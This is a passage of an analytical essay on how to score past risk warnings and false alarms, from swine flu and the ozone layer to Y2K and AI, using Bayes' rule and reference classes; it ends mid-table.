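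| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk can increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case passed both parts of the test | Saccharin |

The four threats that passed have little in common. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of swine flu that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December because it appeared to be causing a rare nerve disease. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccinations cannot explain why there was no epidemic.

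In 1977 the United States required warning labels for saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies had suggested harm, and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the early 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to ruin as much corn as in 1970. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

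A false alarm can still have been worth acting on. Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccine programme, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme made financial sense as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Lawsuits and local spending brought the final bill to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%. The experts who advised Ford had reason to think the risk was higher, since no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. A record that marks warnings only as "right" or "wrong" would count their advice as a mistake.

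### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but thought Hansen and colleagues had used poor criteria. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objected that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, he said they had treated deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, and had counted the fear of dioxin as justified partly by assuming that children swallowed contaminated soil. Cox argued that criteria like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the search found so few false alarms.

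Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that the categories involve judgement and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They respond that they have set out their criteria and classifications so that others can repeat the analysis, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. Setting out the criteria is a good answer to a charge of bias, but the number of cases is a weaker one, because if a criterion is too lenient, applying it to 88 cases does not correct it.

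Whether the warnings about acid rain count as correct depends on how much harm is required. Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore class it as a real risk. The critics were wrong that there was no problem, but they were closer to the truth about most forests.

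The test also makes it harder to show that a warning was false than that it was sound. A risk counts as real once there is evidence of a hazard and of exposure, but a warning counts as a false positive only if there is broad agreement that there is no harm. Such agreement is rare. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in people. Many groundless warnings could therefore stay in the "jury is still out" category for decades, much as a claim that something will never happen stays unresolved.

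In a critique published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance complains that this category includes genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The complaint is mistaken about MMR, which Hansen and Tickner list as an unregulated alarm, but it does reveal a gap in the test. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates fell in Britain because parents were afraid. Most people would call that a harmful false alarm, yet it cannot be a regulatory false positive because no government restricted the vaccine. Other unregulated alarms were sound, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

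The share of false alarms among the 88 is therefore uncertain. It is 5% if only the four count, 41% if all 32 unresolved cases also turn out to be false alarms, and 53% if the 11 unregulated cases count too.

### A false-alarm rate needs a list of warnings

Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases would not give the false-alarm rate for warnings, because the study included a warning only if a critic had later called it baseless. It therefore omits thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, because nobody calls that warning baseless, and it omits warnings that everyone has forgotten. The 4 out of 88 is closer to a measure of how often critics of regulation were right, and it is a rough one because 32 cases are unresolved.

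Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. But the agency's editors chose the neglected warnings because they proved right, and the number on the list depended on how many the editors decided to include. Comparing that number with the four false positives therefore doesn't show which mistake is more common.

An earlier period offers a better denominator. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, Mazur took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless chose them for being controversial, whether or not the warnings were true. Judging them about 30 years later, Mazur found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, a false-alarm rate of 42% (95% interval about 26% to 59%).

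Among health warnings prominent enough to cause a public dispute, a bit more than half were sound. The rate might be quite different for warnings that drew little attention. Graders also disagree about individual cases. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. The review in Resources classifies that warning as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unresolved.

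Mazur also looked for signs that would have helped people judge a warning at the time. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares were less likely to be true. The amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was true. These patterns come from 31 cases and have exceptions, such as the DDT warning from Rachel Carson, a writer outside any research institution, which appeared at a time of other scares.

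### The dispute over older fears

People who think fears about AI are overblown often cite older fears, such as those about coffee or the fear that television would stop people reading. In *the doomers were right*, a 2025 essay, algon33 answers that many of these warnings came true. The essay's examples include machines putting textile workers out of work, books making people worse at memorising long poems, as Socrates had feared, and easier divorce leading to more divorces. algon33 argues that later generations call these warnings foolish because they value the gains and no longer miss what was lost.

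algon33 thinks most of the changes were worth it and admits that the warnings were often vague or exaggerated. People said that coffee houses would destroy society, when a more accurate forecast would have been that rebels would meet in them. The essay therefore supports a narrower claim than its title. Many older warnings named a real effect but overstated how bad it would be, and whether the effect was bad at all depends on the grader's values.

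Some of the examples also fail to establish cause. The essay states as fact, without evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books. One reader pointed out that a change in the law sometimes reflects a trend that was already under way and would have continued without it. Another replied with failed warnings, including a prediction that the Rapture would come the month before and the fear that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism. The same reader then objected, more usefully, that picking examples on either side is a poor way to judge a new warning. The reader added that showing that people do not overestimate new dangers requires collecting unbiased data, but nobody in the exchange did so.

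Warnings that technology will destroy civilisation are a separate group. In his 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that they have followed the same social pattern for a century. Intellectuals describe something that would be catastrophic if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then make much looser assumptions to produce a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, though usually nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the fear of AI is the latest example.

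Scoring the essay's main examples separately gives a more mixed record:

| Warning | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing will wipe out European civilisation (Stanley Baldwin, 1932) | Another great war | Failed |
| Overpopulation will bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s (Paul Ehrlich, 1968) | None | Failed |
| Industrial pollution will make the world uninhabitable (1970s) | Emissions keep growing | Untested, because rich countries cut them |
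| Nuclear war will end civilisation | A nuclear war between major powers | Untested |
| AI will exterminate humanity | Somebody builds AI far more capable than people | Open |

Baldwin's warning had the fairest test. In the Second World War, air forces bombed cities on a huge scale, and civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Baldwin's contemporaries who expected the bombing of cities were right, but they misjudged its consequences, the same kind of error algon33 found in older warnings.

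The threat of nuclear war has not had such a test. Landau-Taylor cites evidence against one part of it, the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as forecast, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. This weakens the theory, but the evidence comes from oil fires and wildfires rather than burning cities, and a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people even without a nuclear winter.

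The social pattern is poor evidence that a warning is false, since true warnings spread in much the same way. Chemists first described the threat to the ozone layer in a technical journal, and newspapers then simplified and dramatised it. To show otherwise, Landau-Taylor would need to find the pattern less often among warnings that came true, which the Palladium essay does not examine. Landau-Taylor does grant that each prediction should be examined on its own merits.

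Landau-Taylor's best argument is that in each case people moved without justification from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon", and careful writers avoided giving a date, so nobody could prove them wrong. A warning with no date does deserve less credit for not having been proved wrong. But there are many dated forecasts of the AI capability that the warning presupposes, and in the surveys since 2022 researchers' dates were mostly too late. That record lends some support to the claim that the capability will arrive soon, but it cannot show that a machine with it would kill anyone.

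### Warnings that people acted on

A grader who looks only at outcomes can misjudge a warning, as the case of the ozone layer shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. The layer is now recovering, and a United Nations assessment expected most of it to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

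The ozone layer did not collapse, but the warning should be judged against a world in which nobody acted. Some critics judged it wrong, and the destruction of the ozone layer is one of the 88 alleged false alarms because of a 1994 book, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without action, with CFC production growing by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. The estimate depends on the model, but the hole over Antarctica had already shown that CFCs could destroy ozone faster than chemists expected.

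A count of false alarms can be badly distorted if it ignores the precautions people took. Suppose that people issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are sound. They prevent the harm in 30 of those 40 cases by acting in time, and it occurs in the other ten. Someone who checks only whether harm occurred will count 90 false alarms, when there were really 60. If people had acted in time on fewer of the sound warnings, the same method would have counted fewer false alarms.

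The opposite error is to excuse every failed warning by saying that precautions worked. The year-2000 bug is harder to score than ozone because it is unclear how much the precautions mattered. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the work was unnecessary. Defenders of the work reply that those countries depended less on computers and used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired. Countries with less to fix may also have chosen to spend less, so the comparison is not a fair test.

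Tests run before 2000 are better evidence. When engineers set computers' clocks to the last minute of 1999, many systems failed. A few unrepaired faults also did damage. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The warning that unrepaired programs would fail was right. Some people also predicted, wrongly, that power and food supplies would break down even after the repairs.

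A record of warnings needs a separate label for harms that people prevented. A grader should use it only when there is evidence that the harm would otherwise have happened, such as a failed test or damage in a place that took no precautions. If the absence of harm were enough, the label could excuse any warning that didn't come true.

### Forecasts that nobody could survive to confirm

If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Any list people compile will therefore show such forecasts failing every time, whether the danger was slight or severe.

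Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that past frequencies underestimate the risk of events that might kill everyone, because nobody could observe the histories in which everyone died. They called those histories the "anthropic shadow". Max Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier gone further. They reasoned that if intelligent life needs billions of years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet was lucky, so Earth's long survival cannot rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

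In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a world in which a supervolcano erupts before each generation with an unknown probability *P*. Life survives each eruption with a known probability *Q*. After *n* generations, somebody finds traces of *k* eruptions, all of which life survived, and wants to estimate *P*.

Two effects pull in opposite directions. Among worlds that survive, eruptions are rarer than P would suggest, because the worlds with the most eruptions tend to be dead. This is the effect behind the anthropic shadow, and it suggests that the true P is higher than the observed frequency. But survival is itself more likely if P is low. The chance of surviving all *n* generations is

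(1 − P + PQ)ⁿ

and the chance of one particular history with *k* eruptions, given survival, is

(PQ)ᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ

Multiplying the two gives

Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The survival terms cancel, and the factor Qᵏ does not depend on P. The rest is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin after *k* heads in *n* tosses. It is highest when P equals *k*/*n*, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to P.

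The main question is whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas thinks they may, and compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died young. But if the researcher picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas writes that neither case is exactly like humanity's position, so an analogy with survivorship bias may mislead. He bases his conclusion on a comparison with coin tosses instead.

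If Thomas is right, the failure of every extinction forecast so far does count for something. How much it counts depends on how high the risk was supposed to be. Suppose that ten technologies in turn each had the same chance of killing everyone:

| Chance of extinction from each technology | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

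Surviving ten technologies is very strong evidence against the view that each had an even chance of causing extinction. It hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1% per technology from one of 1%, and it is quite compatible with 5%, which most people would find alarming. The evidence is limited in this way because there are few cases, so the problem remains even if the anthropic shadow is an illusion. The eleventh technology may also have little in common with the first ten.

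The same history is more informative about disasters that leave survivors. If a famine or a new weapon had killed a quarter of humanity in the past century, people would have recorded it. Landau-Taylor's essay lists warnings of several disasters of about that size, and none occurred. This supports people who doubt such warnings, although government precautions may have prevented some of the disasters. The absence of these disasters is also some evidence about the risk of extinction, because many dangers that could kill everyone would probably cause smaller catastrophes more often.

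### Warnings and reassurances about AI

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. The table lists only well-known statements on four subjects, so it cannot show how often such warnings are false alarms.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonation | Warning | No sign of serious harm from GPT-2; right about later models |
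| Eric Schmidt, June 2023 | AI fakes will make the 2024 elections "a mess" | Warning | Failed on most readings |
| Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, October 2023 | Fears about AI and misinformation are overblown | Reassurance | Held in 2024; open for later elections |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Warning | Right about the direction; timing unclear |
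| The same agency, January 2024 | The more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks are unlikely before 2025 | Reassurance | Held |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | In two to three years AI may enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | Warning | Open |

**GPT-2.** In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay probably does not explain the lack of evidence, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of fake news followed.

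OpenAI's warning looks like a false alarm for GPT-2 itself, as critics said. But OpenAI had written only that people *could* misuse such models, and Mullins would have excluded a claim that weak. The warning was sound for the technology more broadly, since propagandists and fraudsters have used later models for the purposes OpenAI listed.

**Election deepfakes.** Eric Schmidt, whose forecasts about AI and mathematics were unusually accurate, told CNBC in June 2023 that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI fakes. In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that such fears were overblown. They wrote that most people see little misinformation and that those who want it already have plenty.

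Deepfakes did appear in the 2024 elections, but no good evidence emerged that they had decided a major one. In January, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone.

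Precautions may have helped a little. US regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire case, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of candidates in the month before the US vote. But people could make fakes with many other tools, so these measures are unlikely to explain the whole result. A small effect on votes would also be hard to detect. The reassurance held for 2024, when fakes were cruder than they are now, but it is not yet known whether it will hold for later elections.

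**Cyberattacks.** In January 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. On 24 November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attacks used familiar methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

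The agency predicted the kind of harm well. Its timing is harder to judge, because the forecast's two years ended in January 2026 and the marked rise began about eight months later. In November 2025, however, Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. A forecast of any increase had therefore probably come true in time, though a forecast of a large one would have been late. The agency also judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen in the autumn of 2026, so many organisations had heard the warning and not acted on it.

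**Biology.** In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in the missing steps for making biological weapons, letting many more people carry out large attacks. Sceptics replied that a novice would learn little from a chatbot that they couldn't find with a search engine. No such attack is publicly known, but Amodei was warning about what AI would make possible, and AI companies have since added safeguards against this use.

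*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested the capability directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference of one person that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

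For models from mid-2025, the result is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range and in favour of the sceptics. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. By the time Amodei's three years ended in July 2026, the models were much stronger. Both the warning and the reassurance will remain unsettled until somebody runs a larger trial with those models.

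## What the record should do to a belief about AI

When experts object to a new technology, a listener needs to know how often experts have objected to technologies that later arrived, and how often they have objected to technologies that never did. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, combines the two rates. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

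new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the claim's probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts together

Suppose people propose 1,000 technologies and 300 of them arrive, so each starts with a 30% probability of arriving. Experts object to 50% of the technologies that arrive and 80% of those that do not, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The odds before an objection are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.625 gives new odds of about 0.27, so an objection lowers the probability from 30% to about 21%.

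Enthusiasts promise success for 90% of the technologies that arrive and 70% of those that do not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.29. If their promises are independent of the experts' objections, the odds that a technology with both will arrive are about 0.34, or a probability of 26%.

| | Arrive | Do not arrive | Share that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Experts object | 150 | 560 | 21% |
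| Experts object and enthusiasts promise success | 135 | 392 | 26% |
| Experts do not object | 150 | 140 | 52% |

In this invented world, a collector could fill a book with 150 expert objections that proved wrong, and could truthfully add that experts had objected to half of the technologies that arrived. An expert's objection would still lower the probability that a technology will arrive. Printing more of the 150 stories would not change that, because the calculation already includes them. The stories would matter only if they showed that the rates were wrong. If experts turned out to have objected to 80% of the arrivals as well, the ratio would be 1 and their objections would give no evidence either way. An objection would raise the probability only if experts objected more often to technologies that arrived than to those that did not.

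Stories of failed enthusiasts have the same limitation. The enthusiasts in the example made 490 promises that failed, but a promise on its own still raises the probability from 30% to 36%.

Independence here means that, among technologies with the same outcome, an expert's objection makes an enthusiast's promise neither more nor less likely. This may be false, because enthusiasts might defend whatever experts attack, promising success for 90% of the attacked technologies that arrive and 90% of those that don't. The promise would then provide no evidence about the outcome, and the probability would stay at 21%.

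Most counts of old forecasts, such as Mullins's success rate of about 35%, instead measure the share of promises that came true. That probability already takes the forecast into account, so anyone who starts from it should not raise it again because an enthusiast has made one. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher needs a list of technologies that includes the failures and a record of what people said about each, which the popular tallies of AI predictions do not supply. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress is a reason to give experts' doubts about AI capability less weight than they get in the example, but it comes mainly from questions where progress was fast.

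### Small samples and connected forecasters

A ratio of 0.625 is much less reliable if it comes from a handful of cases. Suppose a researcher found only ten technologies that arrived and ten that did not, and experts objected to five of the arrivals and eight of the others. The ratio is still 0.625, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 1.25. A starting probability of 30% could then become anything from 12% to 35%, so the researcher cannot tell whether an objection makes a technology more or less likely to arrive. With a hundred technologies in each group and the same rates of objection, the range narrows to between 18% and 25%.

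A simple way to allow for a small sample is to add two imaginary cases to each group, one in which experts objected and one in which they didn't. The counts become six objections in 12 arrivals and nine in 12 failures. The ratio rises to 0.67, closer to 1, and the probability becomes 22%.

Counting connected people as independent witnesses causes a much larger error. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds once for each independent signal, so twenty independent enthusiasts would raise a 30% probability to more than 98%, and twenty independent sceptics would reduce it to about one in 28,000. If all twenty rely on the same assumption, they should count once, and the probability becomes 36% with the enthusiasts or 21% with the sceptics. If their signals have a correlation of 0.5, they count as roughly two, and the probability becomes about 41% with the enthusiasts or 15% with the sceptics.

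AI forecasters are connected in this way. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of a set of forecasts to three groups. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting as a hobby, so both groups may overestimate the danger.

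Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, because they think people who want governments to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but someone estimating the risk itself has to consider errors in both directions.

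### Which past cases resemble AI

The 30% in the example came from a class of 1,000 similar technologies. In a real case, somebody has to choose the class. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated why this is difficult with an English person who has tuberculosis and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. The patient belongs to both classes, which support opposite decisions.

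Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and often treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability face it as well, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. An account that lets people believe anything consistent can avoid the problem, but only by giving them no guidance. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. There is one probability of success given that something is an ambitious research project and another given that it is a computing technology, and neither has to be the one true figure, though someone who must act still has to decide which to rely on.

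Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when there are many individuals to predict, but cannot settle the probability for any one of them. An insurer can compare its predictions for thousands of drivers with their accidents and correct its predictions for the groups where they were off. Nobody can do this for the arrival of superintelligence, because it will happen at most once.

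*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI, or human-level AI, from past research efforts. The method treats each year since 1956 as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson used four reference classes to guess the chance in the first year. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, it was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. Famous mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170. The other two classes gave only upper limits, which were about 1 in 130 for technologies that transform work and between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100 for high-impact technologies under development in 2020.

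If the first-year chance is 1/*N*, Davidson's standard assumptions give this chance of AGI by the end of 2036, for someone who knows only that nobody had built it by the end of 2020:

16 / (*N* + 79)

The 16 is the number of years from 2021 to 2036, and the 79 is those 16 years plus the 64 earlier failures, minus one. The result is 12% if *N* is 50, 4% if *N* is 300 (Davidson's preferred value) and 0.5% if *N* is 3,000, so the choice of class changes the answer by a factor of more than 20. The central estimate of 4% rises to 8% if attempts are measured by the amount of research done instead of by years, and to 15% if they are measured by computing power.

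The method deliberately ignores how close AI seems to be to the goal. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calculation for *N* = 300 gives only 2.6% for the following ten years, down from 4% for the original 16. The estimate therefore falls over the period in which AI improved fastest. Davidson offered it as a starting point that other evidence should change. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists the missing evidence as a weakness and argues that it made the near-term estimates too high, because AI was then so far from human ability. AI systems have since solved famous open problems and taken on day-long software tasks, so the missing evidence now mostly suggests that the estimates are too low.

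Albright graded about 80% of computing forecasts as correct. This record supports optimism about AI, but mainly for forecasts that extend a steady trend.

**General-purpose technologies**, inventions with uses throughout the economy, usually take a long time to pay off. Understanding AI describes the economist Paul David's example of the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories drove every machine from one large shaft, and owners had to redesign the whole building before a separate motor at each workstation was worth having. Intel released its first general-purpose microchips in the early 1970s, but the American productivity boom that computers may have contributed to did not begin until 1997.

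Critics also put AI warnings in the same class as earlier prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed.

| Class | What happened in past cases | What it can help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects | Success was rare in any one year | When somebody will build AGI |
| Computing | Many trends in cost and use continued | Whether present trends will continue |
| General-purpose technologies | Wide use took decades | When AI will change the whole economy |
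| Predicted apocalypses | The predicted end did not come | Whether AI will destroy civilisation |

Some of the disagreement between these classes disappears when each is applied to the question it fits. AI could reach human ability in a few years and still take decades to show up in productivity figures, as electric motors did. A slow spread through factories and offices also does not imply that a dangerous capability will arrive slowly.

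Success rates can differ as much between narrow reference classes as between broad ones. Gary Marcus has cited a study by MIT researchers in which 95% of companies' AI pilot projects produced little or no return. Understanding AI found that the 95% referred to custom-built tools, and that 40% of pilots using general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use. A company estimating its own chances would start from 5% or 40%, depending on which kind of tool it was buying.

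A technology can also stop belonging to a reference class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on choosing between classes, suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted an enormous amount. The essay's main criticism is that people can often see which class was best only in hindsight, as with the Covid-19 pandemic.

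The choice of reference class usually matters more than the testimony. In the invented example, the combined testimony of the sceptics and enthusiasts multiplies the odds by about 0.8, which lowers a 5% starting probability to 4% and an 80% one to 76%.

### The dispute over the outside view

The *outside view* is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* is one based on the details of the case itself. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with an example from a 1993 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Kahneman had belonged to a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The project ended up taking eight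 years.

Yudkowsky (2010) accepts evidence of this kind but objects to how people extend it. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. They would have forecast better by using that answer and ignoring their plans. Yudkowsky thinks this method works because the new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls.

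Self-improving AI has no such barrel, in his view, so each side picks a class that suits its conclusion. He calls this "reference class tennis". A pseudonymous blogger, taw, put belief in an AI-driven "singularity" in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never once come true. Hanson compared AI with earlier jumps in the rate of growth:

| Period | Time to double |
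|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years |
| Industry | 15 years at present |

Hanson concluded that the next period might double the economy every week or two. His table has only three transitions, with speed-ups of roughly 150, 270 and 60 times. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by these figures gives a range of three weeks to three months, so even someone who accepts this class should treat its answer as very uncertain. Yudkowsky would instead compare AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, a class with two members, but he prefers to reason about causes. All three classes concern the same question, so assigning each class to a different question does not help here.

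Yudkowsky had made a related criticism five years earlier in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He warned that people who choose the relevant cases themselves will probably remember whichever predictions, successful or failed, suit their thesis. Fixing a sampling frame in advance partly addresses this, because it stops people from picking individual cases to suit themselves, though they can still choose the frame.

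Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. He described the outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, with the outside view using surface features whose value is widely known and the inside view using longer chains of reasoning about internal features. He suggested that people examine how well an abstraction such as "self-improving" had worked for others who relied on it. This is reasonable, because causal arguments have a track record too. Simon and Newell also had reasons for their mistaken prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

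*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) makes a narrower complaint about the term itself. People had begun to use "outside view" for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and finding an idea too strange to believe. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that support reference classes do not support these other methods, but sharing a name makes them seem equally well supported. He recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. One reviewer replied that this went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and nobody gives those up. Another commenter still found the term useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms.

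These criticisms are strong against anyone who names a reference class and refuses to consider anything else, but much weaker against someone who starts from a base rate and adjusts it. The details of a case tend to be vivid and to support a plan, which is how Kahneman's colleagues went wrong. People who start from a base rate must find reasons to depart from it. Even a poor reference class can show that a forecast requires something unusual to happen.

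The more closely the past cases resemble one another and the new one, the less new evidence should move a forecast from the base rate. Davidson's method sets this with the number of "virtual successes". If a forecaster begins with a 1% annual chance of AGI and then sees 100 years without it, the estimate falls by half, to 1 in 200, with one virtual success. With ten, which would make sense only if the class were very uniform, it falls only to 1 in 110. AI belongs loosely to several varied classes, so evidence about AI itself should be able to move the estimate a long way.

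Forecasters can also assign some probability to each approach. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander leaves room for very late dates (after 2045), partly out of respect for people who rely on the outside view.

### Whether extinction by AI has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is too different from anything in the past for base rates to help. They discuss three ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, and relying on a forecaster's judgement. People looking for past cases have used extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

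They contrast this with asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones must be. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

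| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
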